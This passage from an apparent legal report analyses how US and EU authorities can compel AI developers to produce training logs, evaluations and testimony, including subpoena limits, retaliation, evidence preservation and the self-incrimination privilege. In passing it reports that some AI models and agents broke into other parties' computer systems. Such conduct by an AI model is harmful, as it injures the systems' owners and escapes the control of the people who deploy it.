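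Once the commissioners reject a petition, the company can comply or wait to see whether the agency asks a court to enforce the demand. The company generally can't sue first, so it has to raise its objections in the agency's suit.

The agency has most of the advantages in court. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation, a group that campaigns for limited government, observes that judges decide these cases quickly, usually on written evidence, and rarely refuse to enforce a demand. A judge can still narrow the demand or attach conditions. If the company loses and still refuses, the fine for contempt can grow each day until the company complies.

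*ACICS* shows how long a challenge can take. The CFPB sent its demand on 25 August 2015, rejected the petition on 8 October and sued on 29 October. The appeals court ruled in April 2017, almost 20 months after the demand. A developer might release several new models in that time.

### Entry and inspection

The Fourth Amendment matters much more when officials want to inspect the premises themselves. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the owner of an Idaho plumbing and electrical business refused to let a federal safety inspector into its working area. The Supreme Court held that the inspector needed a warrant, but that he could get one without suspecting a violation if the business had been chosen under a neutral inspection plan.

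The Court has made an exception for closely regulated industries. In *New York v. Burger* (1987), it let police inspect a Brooklyn junkyard without a warrant under a state law aimed at the trade in stolen cars. It held that such inspections are allowed only if the regulations serve a substantial government interest, warrantless inspections are necessary to further the regulations, and the law limits inspections with enough certainty and regularity to take the place of a warrant.

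In *Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court voted 5–4 to strike down a city rule that let police read a hotel's guest register on demand and arrest an owner who refused. The rule failed because owners had no chance to ask a neutral decision-maker to review the demand before facing a penalty. An ordinary administrative subpoena would have given them that chance. Officers who feared that an owner would alter the register could guard it until the hearing.

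The city argued that hotels were closely regulated. The majority replied that the Court had recognised only four such industries (liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and junkyards) and that hotels, unlike these, are not inherently dangerous. Justice Antonin Scalia, dissenting, pointed out that lower courts had added pharmacies, nursing homes, barbershops and rabbit dealers to the list. In *An “opportunity for precompliance review” is constitutionally required*, Little reads the decision as narrowing the exception for closely regulated industries.

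No US court has decided how these rules apply to a standing right to query a developer's systems. Suppose Congress gave federal officials a permanent account through which they could search a developer's internal logs and send prompts to its unreleased models. Prompting a model already on sale would raise little difficulty, since any customer can do it. But the logs and unreleased models are private property, and *Patel* looks like the closer fit for them. The official would choose what to look at after getting in, so the developer would have no description of the records to put before a judge.

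The government could argue that frontier AI is a closely regulated industry. It has a good case on danger, especially after the break-ins of 2026, but a weaker one on history, because the first state law on frontier safety took effect only in January 2026 and the majority in *Patel* wanted a comprehensive scheme that puts owners on notice of inspections. Even if a court agreed that the industry is closely regulated, unlimited access at any hour would probably fail *Burger*'s third condition.

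Congress could avoid most of this trouble with careful drafting. If each query went to the developer in writing, and the developer had a day or two to object to a judge before any penalty, the query would work much like a subpoena, and the light test from *Morton Salt* should apply. Congress could also require the developer to leave the logs untouched in the meantime, which would serve the same purpose as the officer guarding the register.

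The Fourth Amendment may apply even if private inspectors are used. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court applied the amendment to drug tests by private railways because federal rules required some of the tests and strongly encouraged the others. A developer could make the same argument about the licensed verifiers in the FRONTIER Act.

### Demands that punish speech

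The First Amendment forbids an agency from demanding documents in retaliation for what the recipient has said, even if the agency has authority over the subject and describes the documents properly. A recipient who can show retaliation may also be able to challenge the demand in court without waiting for the agency to sue.

Media Matters for America, a nonprofit that criticises conservative media, reported in November 2023 that advertisements on Elon Musk's platform X had appeared beside antisemitic posts. Texas and Missouri soon demanded the group's records, and federal judges blocked both demands as probable retaliation. In May 2025 the FTC sent the group a 16-page CID. The FTC asked for, among other things, its methods of evaluating news sources, its communications with similar organisations and its budgets. The FTC did not at first say what violation it suspected.

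A district judge blocked the demand in August 2025. In the D.C. Circuit's *Media Matters for America v. Federal Trade Commission* (2025), two of three judges refused to lift that order while the FTC appealed. They accepted that a recipient must usually wait for the agency to sue before challenging a demand. But Media Matters had shown that it was already being harmed, because partners had stopped talking to it and its editors had held back from stories about the FTC. If it had to wait, the FTC could leave the demand pending indefinitely and no court would ever review it.

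To prove retaliation, a recipient must show that it engaged in protected speech, that the agency's response would deter a person of ordinary firmness from speaking again, and that the speech caused the response. The FTC disputed only the last point. The majority relied on the breadth of the demand, the lack of an explanation, remarks by FTC chair Andrew Ferguson about investigating progressives and advertiser boycotts, and insults that three of his senior staff had directed at Media Matters before he hired them.

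Judge Justin Walker dissented, noting that the FTC had sent 17 demands in an investigation of advertiser boycotts and that no decision-maker at the agency had mentioned Media Matters publicly before the investigation began. The majority conceded that the FTC might eventually prove it would have sent Media Matters the demand anyway, and called the facts unusual.

The appeal ended without a final ruling. On 16 April 2026 the FTC withdrew the demand, telling the court that a settlement with three advertising agencies had resolved the matter, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker. Media Matters (2026) announced on 4 May that the FTC had signed a binding promise never to send it a similar demand. The October order therefore remains a preliminary opinion on an incomplete record, though other recipients of such demands will quote it.

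Those challenging a demand can also cite a Supreme Court decision. New Jersey's attorney general had subpoenaed First Choice Women's Resource Centers, a chain of anti-abortion pregnancy centres, for the identities of its donors. On 29 April 2026 the Court held unanimously that First Choice could challenge the subpoena in federal court, according to DLA Piper's *Supreme Court rules for First Choice in landmark donor privacy decision* (2026). *First Choice Women's Resource Centers, Inc. v. Davenport* (Greenfield, Henthorne and colleagues, 2026) explains that no court had enforced the subpoena, but issuing it had injured the group by deterring donors. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that such demands can chill association even when only officials will see the names, according to Mother Jones' *Supreme Court Just Made It Harder to Investigate Anti-Abortion Crisis Pregnancy Centers* (2026).

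The Supreme Court's decision in *First Choice Women's Resource Centers, Inc. v. Davenport* (2026) allows the challenge to the subpoena to be heard in federal court but doesn't settle whether the subpoena was lawful. The Court sent the case back to the Third Circuit. Dreid (2026) reports in *Media Matters Says Justices' New Ruling Secures Its FTC Win* that, within two days of the ruling, Media Matters was arguing that it also covered FTC demands.

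An AI developer will find it harder to rely on these cases, because an order for training logs doesn't obviously frighten away donors or journalists' sources. METR, the nonprofit evaluator, could rely on them more easily. If the FTC asked it to name its donors, or the employees of AI companies who talk to it in confidence, METR could describe much the same harm as First Choice did.

Curi writes that the FTC's focus on Anthropic appears to confirm the company's warning to investors about disproportionate scrutiny. The three elements of retaliation can help analyze that warning, although it is not a legal claim. Anthropic's public arguments for AI regulation are protected speech, and a company about to sell shares could plausibly say that a federal investigation would deter it from making more such arguments.

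Causation is much less clear. The FTC has also sent demands to OpenAI and to individuals at other companies, and Anthropic's models did break into other people's systems, so the FTC has an obvious legitimate reason to ask questions. To show causation despite that reason, Anthropic would need evidence such as officials' statements linking the investigation to its views, or requests far broader than those sent to companies with similar incidents. An outsider can't tell whether the requests were that broad without the text of the demands.

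### The European test

In the EU, a request for information must be necessary and proportionate. The most useful case on large electronic files is *Meta Platforms Ireland v Commission* (T-451/20), a competition case that the EU's General Court decided in May 2023. The European Commission had ordered Meta, which owns Facebook, to hand over every internal document containing certain search terms, with penalties of up to €8 million for each day of delay. The terms included everyday phrases such as "big question" and "not good for us". Meta argued that they would capture large numbers of irrelevant documents, including some about employees' health and families.

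The court upheld the order. The Commission needed only a reasonable basis, when it made the request, to suppose that the documents would help it decide whether Meta had broken the law. It did not have to prove that each document mattered. The judges examined the search terms that Meta had specifically challenged and declined to reject the rest on a general complaint. A company in this position has to go through the list and show which terms return irrelevant documents, much as an American company is expected to bring evidence of cost under *Morton Salt*.

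Proportionality had more effect on how the Commission read the documents. In 2020 the president of the General Court suspended the order for documents containing sensitive personal data until the two sides set up a virtual data room. A few Commission officials could read those documents there with Meta's lawyers present, and only the relevant ones went into the case file. The court later treated this safeguard as important when it found the order proportionate.

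Meta appealed, so the judgment may not be final. It concerns competition law, but necessity and proportionality are general principles of EU law, and a developer could rely on them against a request under Article 91 of the AI Act. If the Commission asked for every message containing "unsafe", the developer could show how many were unrelated to the model and propose a data room for the sensitive ones.

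### Keeping the evidence

A developer must keep relevant records while it disputes a demand for them. Under US law, the duty to preserve evidence begins when a company can reasonably foresee litigation, which may be well before a demand arrives. A serious injury, a letter from an agency or a public report of a break-in could each trigger the duty. The company must then suspend routine deletion of relevant records and tell the employees who hold them to preserve them.

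Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure governs electronic records that a party loses because it failed to take reasonable steps to preserve them. If the loss harms the other side and nothing can replace the records, the judge may order whatever is necessary to repair the harm. If the party meant to deprive its opponent of the evidence, the judge can tell the jury to presume that the records were unfavourable, or decide the case against that party.

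During the litigation over its Play Store, Google left employees to decide whether to save internal chats, which were otherwise deleted after 24 hours. In 2023 Judge James Donato ruled that Google had failed in its duty to preserve evidence. He later told jurors that they could infer that the lost chats would have hurt Google's case, and they found against the company.

The federal crime of destroying records to obstruct an investigation also covers destruction "in contemplation of" one that hasn't begun, so a short deletion schedule is lawful only while the company doesn't intend it to obstruct an investigation. An engineer who deletes the logs on the night of an incident because regulators may ask for them could go to prison, even if no agency has heard of the incident yet.

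Preserving training records is expensive because intermediate copies of a large model take up a great deal of storage. Developers routinely overwrite these copies. The law requires reasonable steps, so a company does not have to keep every copy of every model. The company would be wise to save everything from the runs behind the model in question, record what it discards and why, and get the agency's agreement early.

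### Narrowing the request for training logs

Suppose the FTC sent the example demand and stated in its notice that it is investigating whether the developer misled customers about training the model to refuse dangerous requests. Item (a), the training-data inventory, should survive any objection to breadth. It is one document about one model, it costs little to copy, and it may show whether the developer used the safety data it advertised.

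Suppose that item (b) reads "all logs of all training runs". The word "all" does not in itself invalidate the demand, as the example of the newspapers' payroll records shows. But the developer may have logged 2,000 runs in two years, most of them small experiments or work on other products, with only nine leading to this model. An engineer could give those numbers in a sworn statement and add that exporting everything would occupy four people for five months. The staff, and later a judge, could then weigh those facts.

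The FTC's earlier investigation of OpenAI, which began in 2023, offers a pattern for the narrower version. According to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, that CID asked how the company retrained a model to produce a new version, and what procedures it used to assess risk before release. Questions of this kind tie the records to a decision that the agency wants to understand. The developer might propose that it produce:

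- documents sufficient to identify each run that led to the released model, with its dates, its data and its purpose;
- the complete logs of the stages that trained the model to refuse dangerous requests;
- any record of a decision to shorten, skip or reverse one of those stages;
- an index of the other runs, whose logs it would preserve until the investigation ended.

The FTC can fairly object to the narrowing, because an abandoned run might show that the developer had a safer version and gave it up, and the FTC can't request a run it doesn't know existed. With the index, it can pick out the runs that look important and demand their logs in a second round.

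A court would very probably enforce this version, since each part specifies the records it covers and bears on the conduct described in the notice. The outcome would be less certain if the FTC insisted on all 2,000 runs. The developer's better argument would then be that logs from unrelated products can't show what it told customers about this one. An objection to the burden would be weak, because five months' work for four people would hardly disrupt a large developer.

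## Can a company refuse because the records incriminate it?

A company can't use the Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution to withhold records that incriminate it. The amendment provides that no person "shall be compelled in any criminal case to be a witness against himself", but US courts give this privilege only to human beings. Suppose a developer told customers that its model refused to help with cyberattacks, and its own evaluation shows that managers knew this was false. That could be fraud, and prosecutors can charge a company as well as the people who run it. The developer still can't invoke the privilege to withhold the evaluation.

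Employees have the privilege against self-incrimination, but they can rarely use it to withhold their employer's records. EU law protects companies slightly more: they must hand over documents and facts but don't have to admit that they broke the law.

### Why companies have no privilege

The American rule began with *Hale v. Henkel* (1906). A federal grand jury investigating the tobacco trade summoned Edwin Hale, an officer of MacAndrews & Forbes, which supplied licorice paste to tobacco manufacturers. Hale refused to produce the company's papers. A statute had already given him immunity, so he claimed the privilege against self-incrimination on the company's behalf.

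The U.S. Supreme Court held that a corporation cannot refuse to hand over records because they incriminate it. The Court called the corporation a "creature of the State" and reasoned that the government that charters it and grants it special privileges may check how it has used them. An individual, the Court said, receives no such privileges and owes the public no account of his business. The Court also reasoned that investigators could often detect an illegal combination only from the companies' papers, so many cases would fail if any officer could withhold them.

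MacAndrews & Forbes was still protected against unreasonable searches. The Court thought this subpoena was far too sweeping because it covered every letter the company had received from more than a dozen other companies since its founding. Later decisions such as *Morton Salt* made it much harder to win with that objection.

*Hale* left open whether an officer could withhold company papers to protect himself. In *Wilson v. United States* (1911), the president of a company had its letter books and feared that they would incriminate him. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled that he had to produce them, even if he had written the letters himself and was already facing charges. The books belonged to the company, and he held them only because of his job.

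In *United States v. White* (1944), the Court extended the rule to a labour union. No state had chartered the union, so the reasoning in *Hale* didn't fit. The Court instead asked whether the organisation was so impersonal that it represented its members' common interests rather than their private ones. That test fit a three-person law firm less well than a large union, but in *Bellis v. United States* (1974) the Court still ruled against a former partner because he held the firm's financial records as its representative.

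Lawyers call the result the collective-entity rule. It covers companies, unions, partnerships and other organised groups. In a brief to the Supreme Court, the U.S. Department of Justice (2019) quoted a district judge who applied the rule to limited liability companies, a form that many small businesses use. The rule would also cover a nonprofit evaluator such as METR.

### When handing over papers counts as testimony

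Individuals have more protection than companies, although less than many people expect. The Fifth Amendment stops the government from forcing someone to testify against himself, but not from using what he wrote voluntarily. For example, suppose an independent developer who adapts open-source models and has never formed a company writes in his project notes that his model gives working instructions for theft. The contents of those notes aren't privileged, because nobody forced him to write them.

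Giving the notes to an investigator is different, because the law compels him to do it and the act communicates something. The Supreme Court explained in *Fisher v. United States* (1976) that a person who produces papers in response to a subpoena admits that the papers exist, that he has them, and that he believes they are the ones the subpoena describes. The last admission can help prosecutors prove that the papers are genuine. The protection against being compelled to make such admissions is called the act-of-production doctrine.

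Sometimes the government gains nothing from these admissions. The papers in *Fisher* were accountants' work papers, and the tax authorities already knew that they existed and who had them. The Court called those facts a "foregone conclusion" and ordered production. But in *United States v. Doe* (1984), the owner of an unincorporated business won because the lower courts had found that producing his records would significantly help the government prove that they existed, were his and were authentic.

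*United States v. Hubbell* (2000) began when Kenneth Starr, the independent counsel investigating President Clinton's Whitewater affairs, demanded eleven broad categories of documents from Webster Hubbell, a former senior Justice Department official. Hubbell claimed the privilege against self-incrimination, received immunity for the act of producing the papers, and delivered 13,120 pages. Prosecutors then used their contents to charge him with tax and fraud offences.

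In United States v. Hubbell, the Supreme Court held that prosecutors could not use the papers Hubbell had produced under a grant of immunity to prosecute him. He had needed to search his memory and use his judgement to decide which papers fitted the categories, and the government couldn't show that it had known about them beforehand. A vague demand to an individual is therefore risky for prosecutors. If they ask an individual developer for "all documents about dangerous behaviour", he has to do much of their investigating for them and has a good claim to the privilege against self-incrimination. His claim is weaker if they ask for a test report he has already described on his website.

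### The employee who holds the records

*Fisher* and *Hubbell* rarely help someone who holds records for a company, because of the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Braswell v. United States* (1988). Randy Braswell had traded equipment, land and timber under his own name for 15 years before he incorporated the business in 1980. His wife and mother sat on the board but had no authority over the business. In 1986 a grand jury ordered Braswell, as president, to produce the books of his two companies. He argued that the act of producing them would incriminate him personally, though he didn't claim that their contents were privileged.

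If he had never incorporated, the courts would have had to give him a chance to prove this. But he had, and he lost by five votes to four. Chief Justice William Rehnquist reasoned that a company can act only through people, so when a custodian (the person who holds the records) hands them over, the law treats that as the company's act. If custodians could refuse, companies would in effect have the privilege that *Hale* denied them.

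Braswell proposed that the company appoint someone else to find the records. The majority replied that he was probably the only person who knew where they were, and that he claimed a right not to tell his replacement. The majority gave custodians one protection by barring prosecutors from telling a jury that the defendant personally delivered the records. Prosecutors may still say that the company delivered them, and jurors may infer that a person of the defendant's rank knew what was in them.

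Justice Anthony Kennedy's dissent, joined by two of the Court's liberals and by Antonin Scalia, is more persuasive about what happened. The subpoena named Braswell, and the government told the Court that it often names individuals because it wants the right to make them comply. That made it hard to argue that he was acting only for the company. Kennedy also thought the majority had undermined its own argument, because there was no reason to hide Braswell's part in producing the records from a jury if the act was really the company's.

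Kennedy would have let Braswell claim the privilege and let prosecutors respond by granting him narrow immunity. They could then have used the contents of the books against anyone, including Braswell, but not what he revealed by producing them. The majority feared that prosecutors would later struggle to prove that their other evidence did not derive from his producing the books, and *Hubbell* suggests the fear was reasonable.

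Lawyers have since attacked the collective-entity rule on several grounds. In *Citizens United v. Federal Election Commission* (2010), the Supreme Court held that the government can't restrict political speech just because the speaker is a corporation, which raises the question of why a corporation should have free speech but not this privilege. The idea that an employee gives up protection by taking a job is also hard to reconcile with *Garrity v. New Jersey* (1967), where the Court barred prosecutors from using statements that police officers had made under threat of dismissal. And in *Hubbell*, Justice Clarence Thomas, joined by Scalia, wrote that the Fifth Amendment may originally have protected people from having to hand over any incriminating evidence, including the contents of documents. Justice Neil Gorsuch raised the same history in 2018.

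None of this has yet changed the outcome for companies. In 2018 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, rejected the argument from *Citizens United* in the case that led to the Justice Department's brief, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case. Even if a majority of the justices adopted Thomas's view, individuals would benefit first, and the Court would still have to decide whether a company counts as a person under the Fifth Amendment.

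### One-person companies and former employees

The majority in *Braswell* did not decide whether a company's sole employee and officer must hand over its records. In such a case, jurors would know who produced the records, whatever the prosecutor left out. The Second Circuit, which covers New York, refused to make an exception for this situation in 2010, and the Ninth Circuit also refused in 2018. The independent developer would therefore probably lose his protection if he formed a company to limit his personal liability, even if nothing else about his work changed.

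Courts disagree about whether former employees may claim the privilege over company documents they still have. The Second Circuit held in 1999 that they may, because they no longer act for the company and any production is their own act. The Eleventh Circuit had decided the opposite in 1992, reasoning that a former officer still holds the company's records on its behalf. *Bellis* gives the Eleventh Circuit some support, because the law firm there had dissolved before the subpoena. The Second Circuit's view follows more naturally from *Braswell*, whose reasoning depends on the custodian being the company's agent.

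AI researchers change employers often, so the disagreement could matter. If a researcher leaves with a copy of an unfavourable evaluation, the authority will normally get the original from the developer. Her copy becomes important if the developer has deleted or altered the original. In New York, but probably not in Florida, she could then refuse to produce her copy if doing so would incriminate her, for instance by proving that she took confidential files.

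### Questions to employees

An employee who must hand over records may still refuse to talk about them. In *Curcio v. United States* (1957), a union official told a grand jury that he did not have the union's books and refused to say where they were. The Supreme Court overturned his contempt conviction. His job required him to produce any of the books he had, but not to incriminate himself by answering questions about them. An official who does produce records may have to confirm what they are, because producing them already implies that they are the records demanded.

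Witnesses can claim the privilege before an agency or in a civil lawsuit as well as at a criminal trial. The witness must have reasonable grounds to fear that her answer could help convict her of a crime, even if it would supply only part of the evidence needed. Fear of embarrassment, dismissal or a civil judgment against her employer isn't enough. She normally has to claim the privilege question by question, so she can't refuse to attend.

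In *Baxter v. Palmigiano* (1976), the Supreme Court allowed civil courts to draw unfavourable conclusions from a party's silence, and some courts let a jury hold an employee's silence against the company. A private employer can also generally dismiss someone who won't cooperate with an investigation, because the Fifth Amendment restricts only the government.

A company can't avoid written questions by pointing to employees who won't answer. In *United States v. Kordel* (1970), the Supreme Court said a company must appoint someone who can answer on its behalf without incriminating himself. That person may have to learn the facts from the files and colleagues. If the FTC asks in a CID when the developer learned of a weakness, the developer has to find out and reply, even if its head of safety refuses to discuss it.

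### Immunity

The government can overcome an individual's refusal by granting immunity. Under federal law (18 U.S.C. 6002), a witness who receives an immunity order must answer, but the government can't use her answers, or any evidence it finds through them, to prosecute her, except for lying. The Supreme Court upheld the law in *Kastigar v. United States* (1972), reasoning that it leaves the witness in much the same position as if she had stayed silent.

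Prosecutors may still charge her, but they must prove that all their evidence came from somewhere else. The case of Oliver North, a White House aide in the Iran–Contra affair, shows how difficult that is. Congress gave North immunity and questioned him on national television. A jury later convicted him of three crimes. In 1990 the D.C. Circuit set the convictions aside because his testimony to Congress might have influenced witnesses at the trial, and the prosecutor eventually dropped the case.

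The FTC can issue an immunity order only with the Attorney General's approval, so an agency that mainly wants to understand an incident can't give up a prosecution on its own. The order would protect the witness but not her employer, so prosecutors could use everything she said against the company. That gives them a reason to offer immunity to a junior engineer who saw the test results but had no part in deciding to release the model.

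### Records that the law requires

Even an individual may have to surrender incriminating records if a regulatory law required him to keep them. In *Shapiro v. United States* (1948), wartime price controls required a fruit wholesaler to keep sales records, and the government used those records to prosecute him for breaking the controls. The Supreme Court ruled, again by five votes to four, that the privilege did not cover the records.

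Twenty years later the Court stopped the government from pushing this much further. Federal law required professional gamblers to register and pay a special tax, although nearly every state had made gambling a crime. In *Marchetti v. United States* and *Grosso v. United States* (both 1968), the Court held that gamblers could refuse, because registering amounted to a confession. *Grosso* set out three conditions for the required-records rule:

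- the government's purpose is essentially regulatory;
- the records are of a kind that the regulated person customarily keeps;
- the records have "public aspects" that make them at least comparable to public documents.

Companies have no privilege against self-incrimination, so a safety law needs this rule only against individuals. Few people could be affected at present, because training a model large enough to come under California's SB 53 costs far more than an individual working alone can spend. The rule could matter for a former employee in New York, or for an unincorporated developer if a later law set a lower threshold.

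Evaluations that a safety statute orders should meet the first condition fairly easily. Training a large model is lawful and, unlike the gambling tax, a law that requires every developer above a certain size to test for dangerous abilities doesn't single out a group of likely criminals. A law that required developers to list each crime they had helped a user commit would not meet the condition so easily.

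It is harder to judge whether developers customarily keep these records. The largest developers have tested models before release for several years and publish some of the results, so a court could treat a standard release evaluation as an ordinary business record. But developers would have no history of running a test newly created by the legislature. A developer could say that the government had made him create new evidence against himself, and that situation is much closer to *Marchetti* than to the case of the wholesaler's sales book.

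The "public aspects" condition is the least certain. Lower courts have often found it met when a valid regulatory scheme requires people to keep records and show them to officials, and have applied the rule to car dealers' odometer statements and records of foreign bank accounts. Under that approach, an evaluation that the developer must keep for inspection would qualify. A stricter court might accept a summary that the law makes public but not the unredacted notes behind it, because otherwise Congress could give any private paper "public aspects" just by ordering people to keep it. The stricter reading fits *Marchetti* better, though the looser one has more support in the lower courts.

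An incident report raises a slightly different problem from a routine record, because the developer writes it after the event. The nearest precedent is *California v. Byers* (1971), in which the Supreme Court upheld a law that makes drivers stop after an accident and give their names and addresses. But those details reveal far less than a report on why a model broke into someone else's computers.

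### The European rule on admissions

The European Court of Justice gave companies a limited right to refuse in *Orkem v Commission* (1989). The European Commission suspected a French chemicals company of fixing prices and ordered it to answer questions. The court held that a company must provide the facts it knows and the documents it has, even if they help prove its guilt. But the Commission has to prove the infringement, so it can't force the company to admit one. According to the case summary *Orkem v Commission (Judgment)*, one of the questions the court disallowed asked for details of every measure the company had considered or taken to support higher prices. On the same day, the European Court of Justice (1989) struck out parts of a similar demand to Solvay, a Belgian chemicals company.

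The difference between a fact and an admission is clearer in the Court of First Instance's *Mannesmannröhren-Werke AG v Commission of the European Communities* (2001), which concerned a suspected cartel among steel tube makers. The Commission asked Mannesmann for the dates and places of meetings with competitors, the names of those who attended, and any invitations, minutes and travel records. Mannesmann had to supply all of these. The Commission also asked it to describe the purpose of any meeting for which it couldn't find the documents, and the decisions taken there. The court annulled that part of the request because the Commission already suspected that the purpose was to fix prices, so an honest description could be an admission.

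The court also annulled a question about how some older agreements had influenced decisions at the meetings, because answering would have required Mannesmann to assess the nature of decisions that the Commission thought might be illegal. The judges saw nothing unfair in the purely factual questions, since the company could later argue that its answers and documents meant something different from what the Commission thought.

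EU courts developed this rule in competition cases and have not yet applied it to the AI Act. The reasoning should apply there too, because the courts treat the rights of the defence as a general principle of EU law and the Commission can fine an AI provider that doesn't answer a request under Article 91. The European Commission's *Article 101* requires the Commission to send the provider its preliminary findings and hear the reply before imposing a fine. The provider could use that reply to dispute the Commission's reading of its documents. The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, in force since 10 August 2026, sets out the procedure, including access to the file.

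Suppose the Commission suspects that a provider released a model without dealing with a serious cyberattack risk, in breach of the Act. It might put these four questions to the company:

| Question | Must the company answer? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| On what dates did you test the model's hacking abilities, and who received the results? | Yes | It asks only for facts, like the dates and names in *Mannesmann* |
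| Please provide the minutes of the meeting that approved the release. | Yes | The minutes already exist, even if they are damaging |
| What was the purpose of the meeting on 3 March, and what did you decide there about the failed test? | Probably not | The Commission suspects that the meeting agreed to ignore the risk, so the answer could be an admission |
| To what extent did commercial pressure lead you to release a model with inadequate safeguards? | No | It asks the company to judge its own conduct and assumes the breach |

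The FTC could ask an American company all four questions, and the company would have no privilege against answering them. The company might object to the wording of the last question, but it would still have to explain why it released the model.

The Commission may rarely need to ask the forbidden questions, because the company's own assessment of the risk may already be in the documentation that the AI Act requires, which the Commission can request. A provider could object that the duty to write the assessment itself forced it to confess, but it would have written the assessment before release, when nobody was accusing it of anything. The objection is stronger against the Act's duty to report serious incidents, because by then the provider may have good reason to think that it broke the law. No EU court has decided the point.

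### The European right to silence for individuals

The European Court of Justice established in *DB v Commissione Nazionale per le Società e la Borsa (Consob)* (2021) that individuals in the EU have a much fuller right to silence than companies. Consob, which supervises Italy's financial markets, fined a man €300,000 for insider dealing and another €50,000 for refusing to answer its questions. Italy's constitutional court asked whether EU law required a penalty for silence. According to Pereira de Sousa's (2021) commentary on the case, the Italian government argued that the rule for companies should apply to individuals by analogy.

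The court refused, holding that an authority can't punish individuals for withholding answers that might establish their liability for a crime, or for an administrative offence whose penalty is criminal in nature. Judges decide whether a penalty is criminal in nature by looking at how national law classifies the offence, what kind of offence it is, and how severe the penalty could be. Individuals can also withhold plain facts that could later support a prosecution, which a company would have to supply. This right does not excuse them from attending a hearing or let them keep postponing it.

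The judges drew on *Saunders v. United Kingdom* (1996), a European Court of Human Rights decision. Government inspectors had made Ernest Saunders, the former head of the drinks company Guinness, answer questions about a takeover, and prosecutors later used his answers at his criminal trial. The European court ruled that this made the trial unfair. Parliament responded by restricting the use of compelled answers in later prosecutions, but it still let inspectors compel them. This is a use limit, a rule that lets an authority receive information but restricts what it may later be used to prove.

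### England, Canada and Australia

English companies can claim the privilege against self-incrimination, as the Court of Appeal held in *Triplex Safety Glass v Lancegaye* (1939). However, Parliament has removed or restricted it in many of the statutes that regulators rely on.

The Supreme Court of Canada held in *R. v. Amway* (1989) that a company can't claim the constitutional right not to testify against itself, because a company can't be a witness.

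Australia's High Court held in *Environment Protection Authority v Caltex* (1993), a pollution case, that companies cannot use the privilege against self-incrimination to withhold documents. The federal Evidence Act 1995 also denies the privilege to companies required to answer questions under federal law.

### The release evaluation and the head of safety

The developer that received the example demand would have to produce item (d), the evaluation that decided the model's release, even though the head of safety signed it and it shows she knew about a weakness. If the evaluation is in her office, she must hand it over herself, but prosecutors couldn't tell a jury that she did. The company would also have to produce it in the EU, because it is an existing document. The only privilege that might let the developer withhold it is lawyer-client privilege, which companies do have.

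An employee may have a private notebook about an evaluation. American courts decide whether it belongs to the company by looking at why she wrote it, who else could read it, and whether her job required it. If she used it to run meetings, it is probably a company record. If she kept it at home to record her own worries, it is probably hers, and she could argue that producing it would incriminate her. But its contents would have no protection if investigators lawfully obtained the notebook another way, such as with a search warrant.

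The privilege matters most for item (f), her testimony. She must attend if the FTC orders it, but she can refuse particular questions. For example, she could refuse to say whether she read the evaluation before the release if she later assured customers that the model was safe, because her answer could help prove fraud. She could not refuse if the only possible consequence were a civil penalty for the company. Curi reported that the FTC ordered executives at Anthropic to testify, and they have the same right.

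An employee questioned about a release should have her own lawyer, because the company may want her to answer everything so that it looks cooperative, or may want to blame her for the release. If she stays silent, the company must still have someone else answer written questions about the same events, and that person may rely on documents she wrote. In the EU, the Commission can't question employees under Article 91, so she would need the right to silence recognised in *DB v Consob* mainly if a national authority investigated her personally.

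### Whether companies should have the privilege

Supporters of a corporate privilege can point out that companies face criminal punishment and have most of the other rights of a defendant, including protection against a second trial for the same offence. Convicting a company can also hurt employees who did nothing wrong. Arthur Andersen, one of the world's largest accounting firms, collapsed after a jury convicted it of obstruction in 2002, and thousands of these employees lost their jobs. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction three years later, too late to save the firm. Supporters can argue that if the state has to prove its case against an individual without that person's help, it should have to do the same against a company when thousands of livelihoods are at stake.

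But that is a reason to be careful about when to prosecute companies, not a reason to let them withhold evidence. The usual justification for the privilege is that it's cruel to make a person choose between accusing herself, lying under oath and going to jail for contempt. A company never faces that choice. Its employees may, and they keep their own right to refuse to testify.

A corporate privilege would also be especially harmful in AI cases. Investigators of a plane crash can examine the wreckage, but when an AI agent breaks into another company's systems, the victim may have a record of the intrusion, while the records of the agent's instructions, the tests it failed and the decision to run it are all in the developer's files. If developers could withhold those files whenever they were incriminating, the worst misconduct would be the hardest to investigate. England's experience suggests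 that legislators would soon respond by removing the privilege, one statute at a time.

The case for protecting the individual who has to produce the records is much stronger. Kennedy's proposal would give investigators the same documents and restrict only how they could use the custodian's act of producing them. It would make some prosecutions of executives harder, as the *Hubbell* case did, but the government could often avoid the problem by getting the records from someone it didn't intend to charge.

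The European rule also has some merit. A company that will be fined unless it describes its own decision as reckless is likely to have lawyers write an evasive answer that doesn't help anyone understand what went wrong. Congress could forbid questions that demand such an admission in AI investigations, and officials would lose little, because they would still receive the evaluation, the minutes and the logs, and could judge for themselves whether the decision was reckless.

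## When lawyers commission the tests

Lawyer-client privilege could let a developer keep a damaging test report from an investigator, so developers have a reason to put lawyers in charge of testing. Some law firms now sell this as a service. No court seems to have published a ruling yet on whether privilege protects a developer's own safety evaluations when lawyers are in charge of them. Judges have often ruled on a similar arrangement, in which a hacked company's lawyers hired experts to investigate the breach, and several of those companies had to hand over the experts' report.

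### What a company can tell its lawyers in confidence

The leading case on how attorney-client privilege applies to companies is the Supreme Court's *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981). Accountants had found that a foreign subsidiary of Upjohn, a drug maker, was making payments to government officials. Upjohn's general counsel sent a questionnaire to managers around the world, and the company's lawyers interviewed dozens of people. The tax authorities demanded the answers. An appeals court ruled that only the senior people who would act on the legal advice counted as the client. The Supreme Court disagreed, because the employees who know what went wrong are often less senior.

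A developer's lawyer can therefore question a junior engineer about a failed test in confidence. But the attorney-client privilege belongs to the company, so the company can later give prosecutors the interview notes without the engineer's permission.

The privilege covers communications but not facts. The tax authorities could still ask Upjohn's managers whom they had paid. If an engineer watches a model write a working computer virus and then tells the company's lawyer, the FTC can ask her what she saw but not what she told the lawyer. Sending an existing document to a lawyer doesn't make it privileged.

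Work product protection covers material that a company, its lawyers or their consultants prepare because they expect litigation, which can include a technical report that no lawyer wrote. An opponent can overcome this protection by showing a substantial need for the material and no other practical way to get the equivalent, though judges protect a lawyer's own opinions more strictly. An opponent who can run the same prompts on the same AI model hardly needs the developer's test report, but if the tested version has been deleted, the opponent may have no other way to learn how it behaved.

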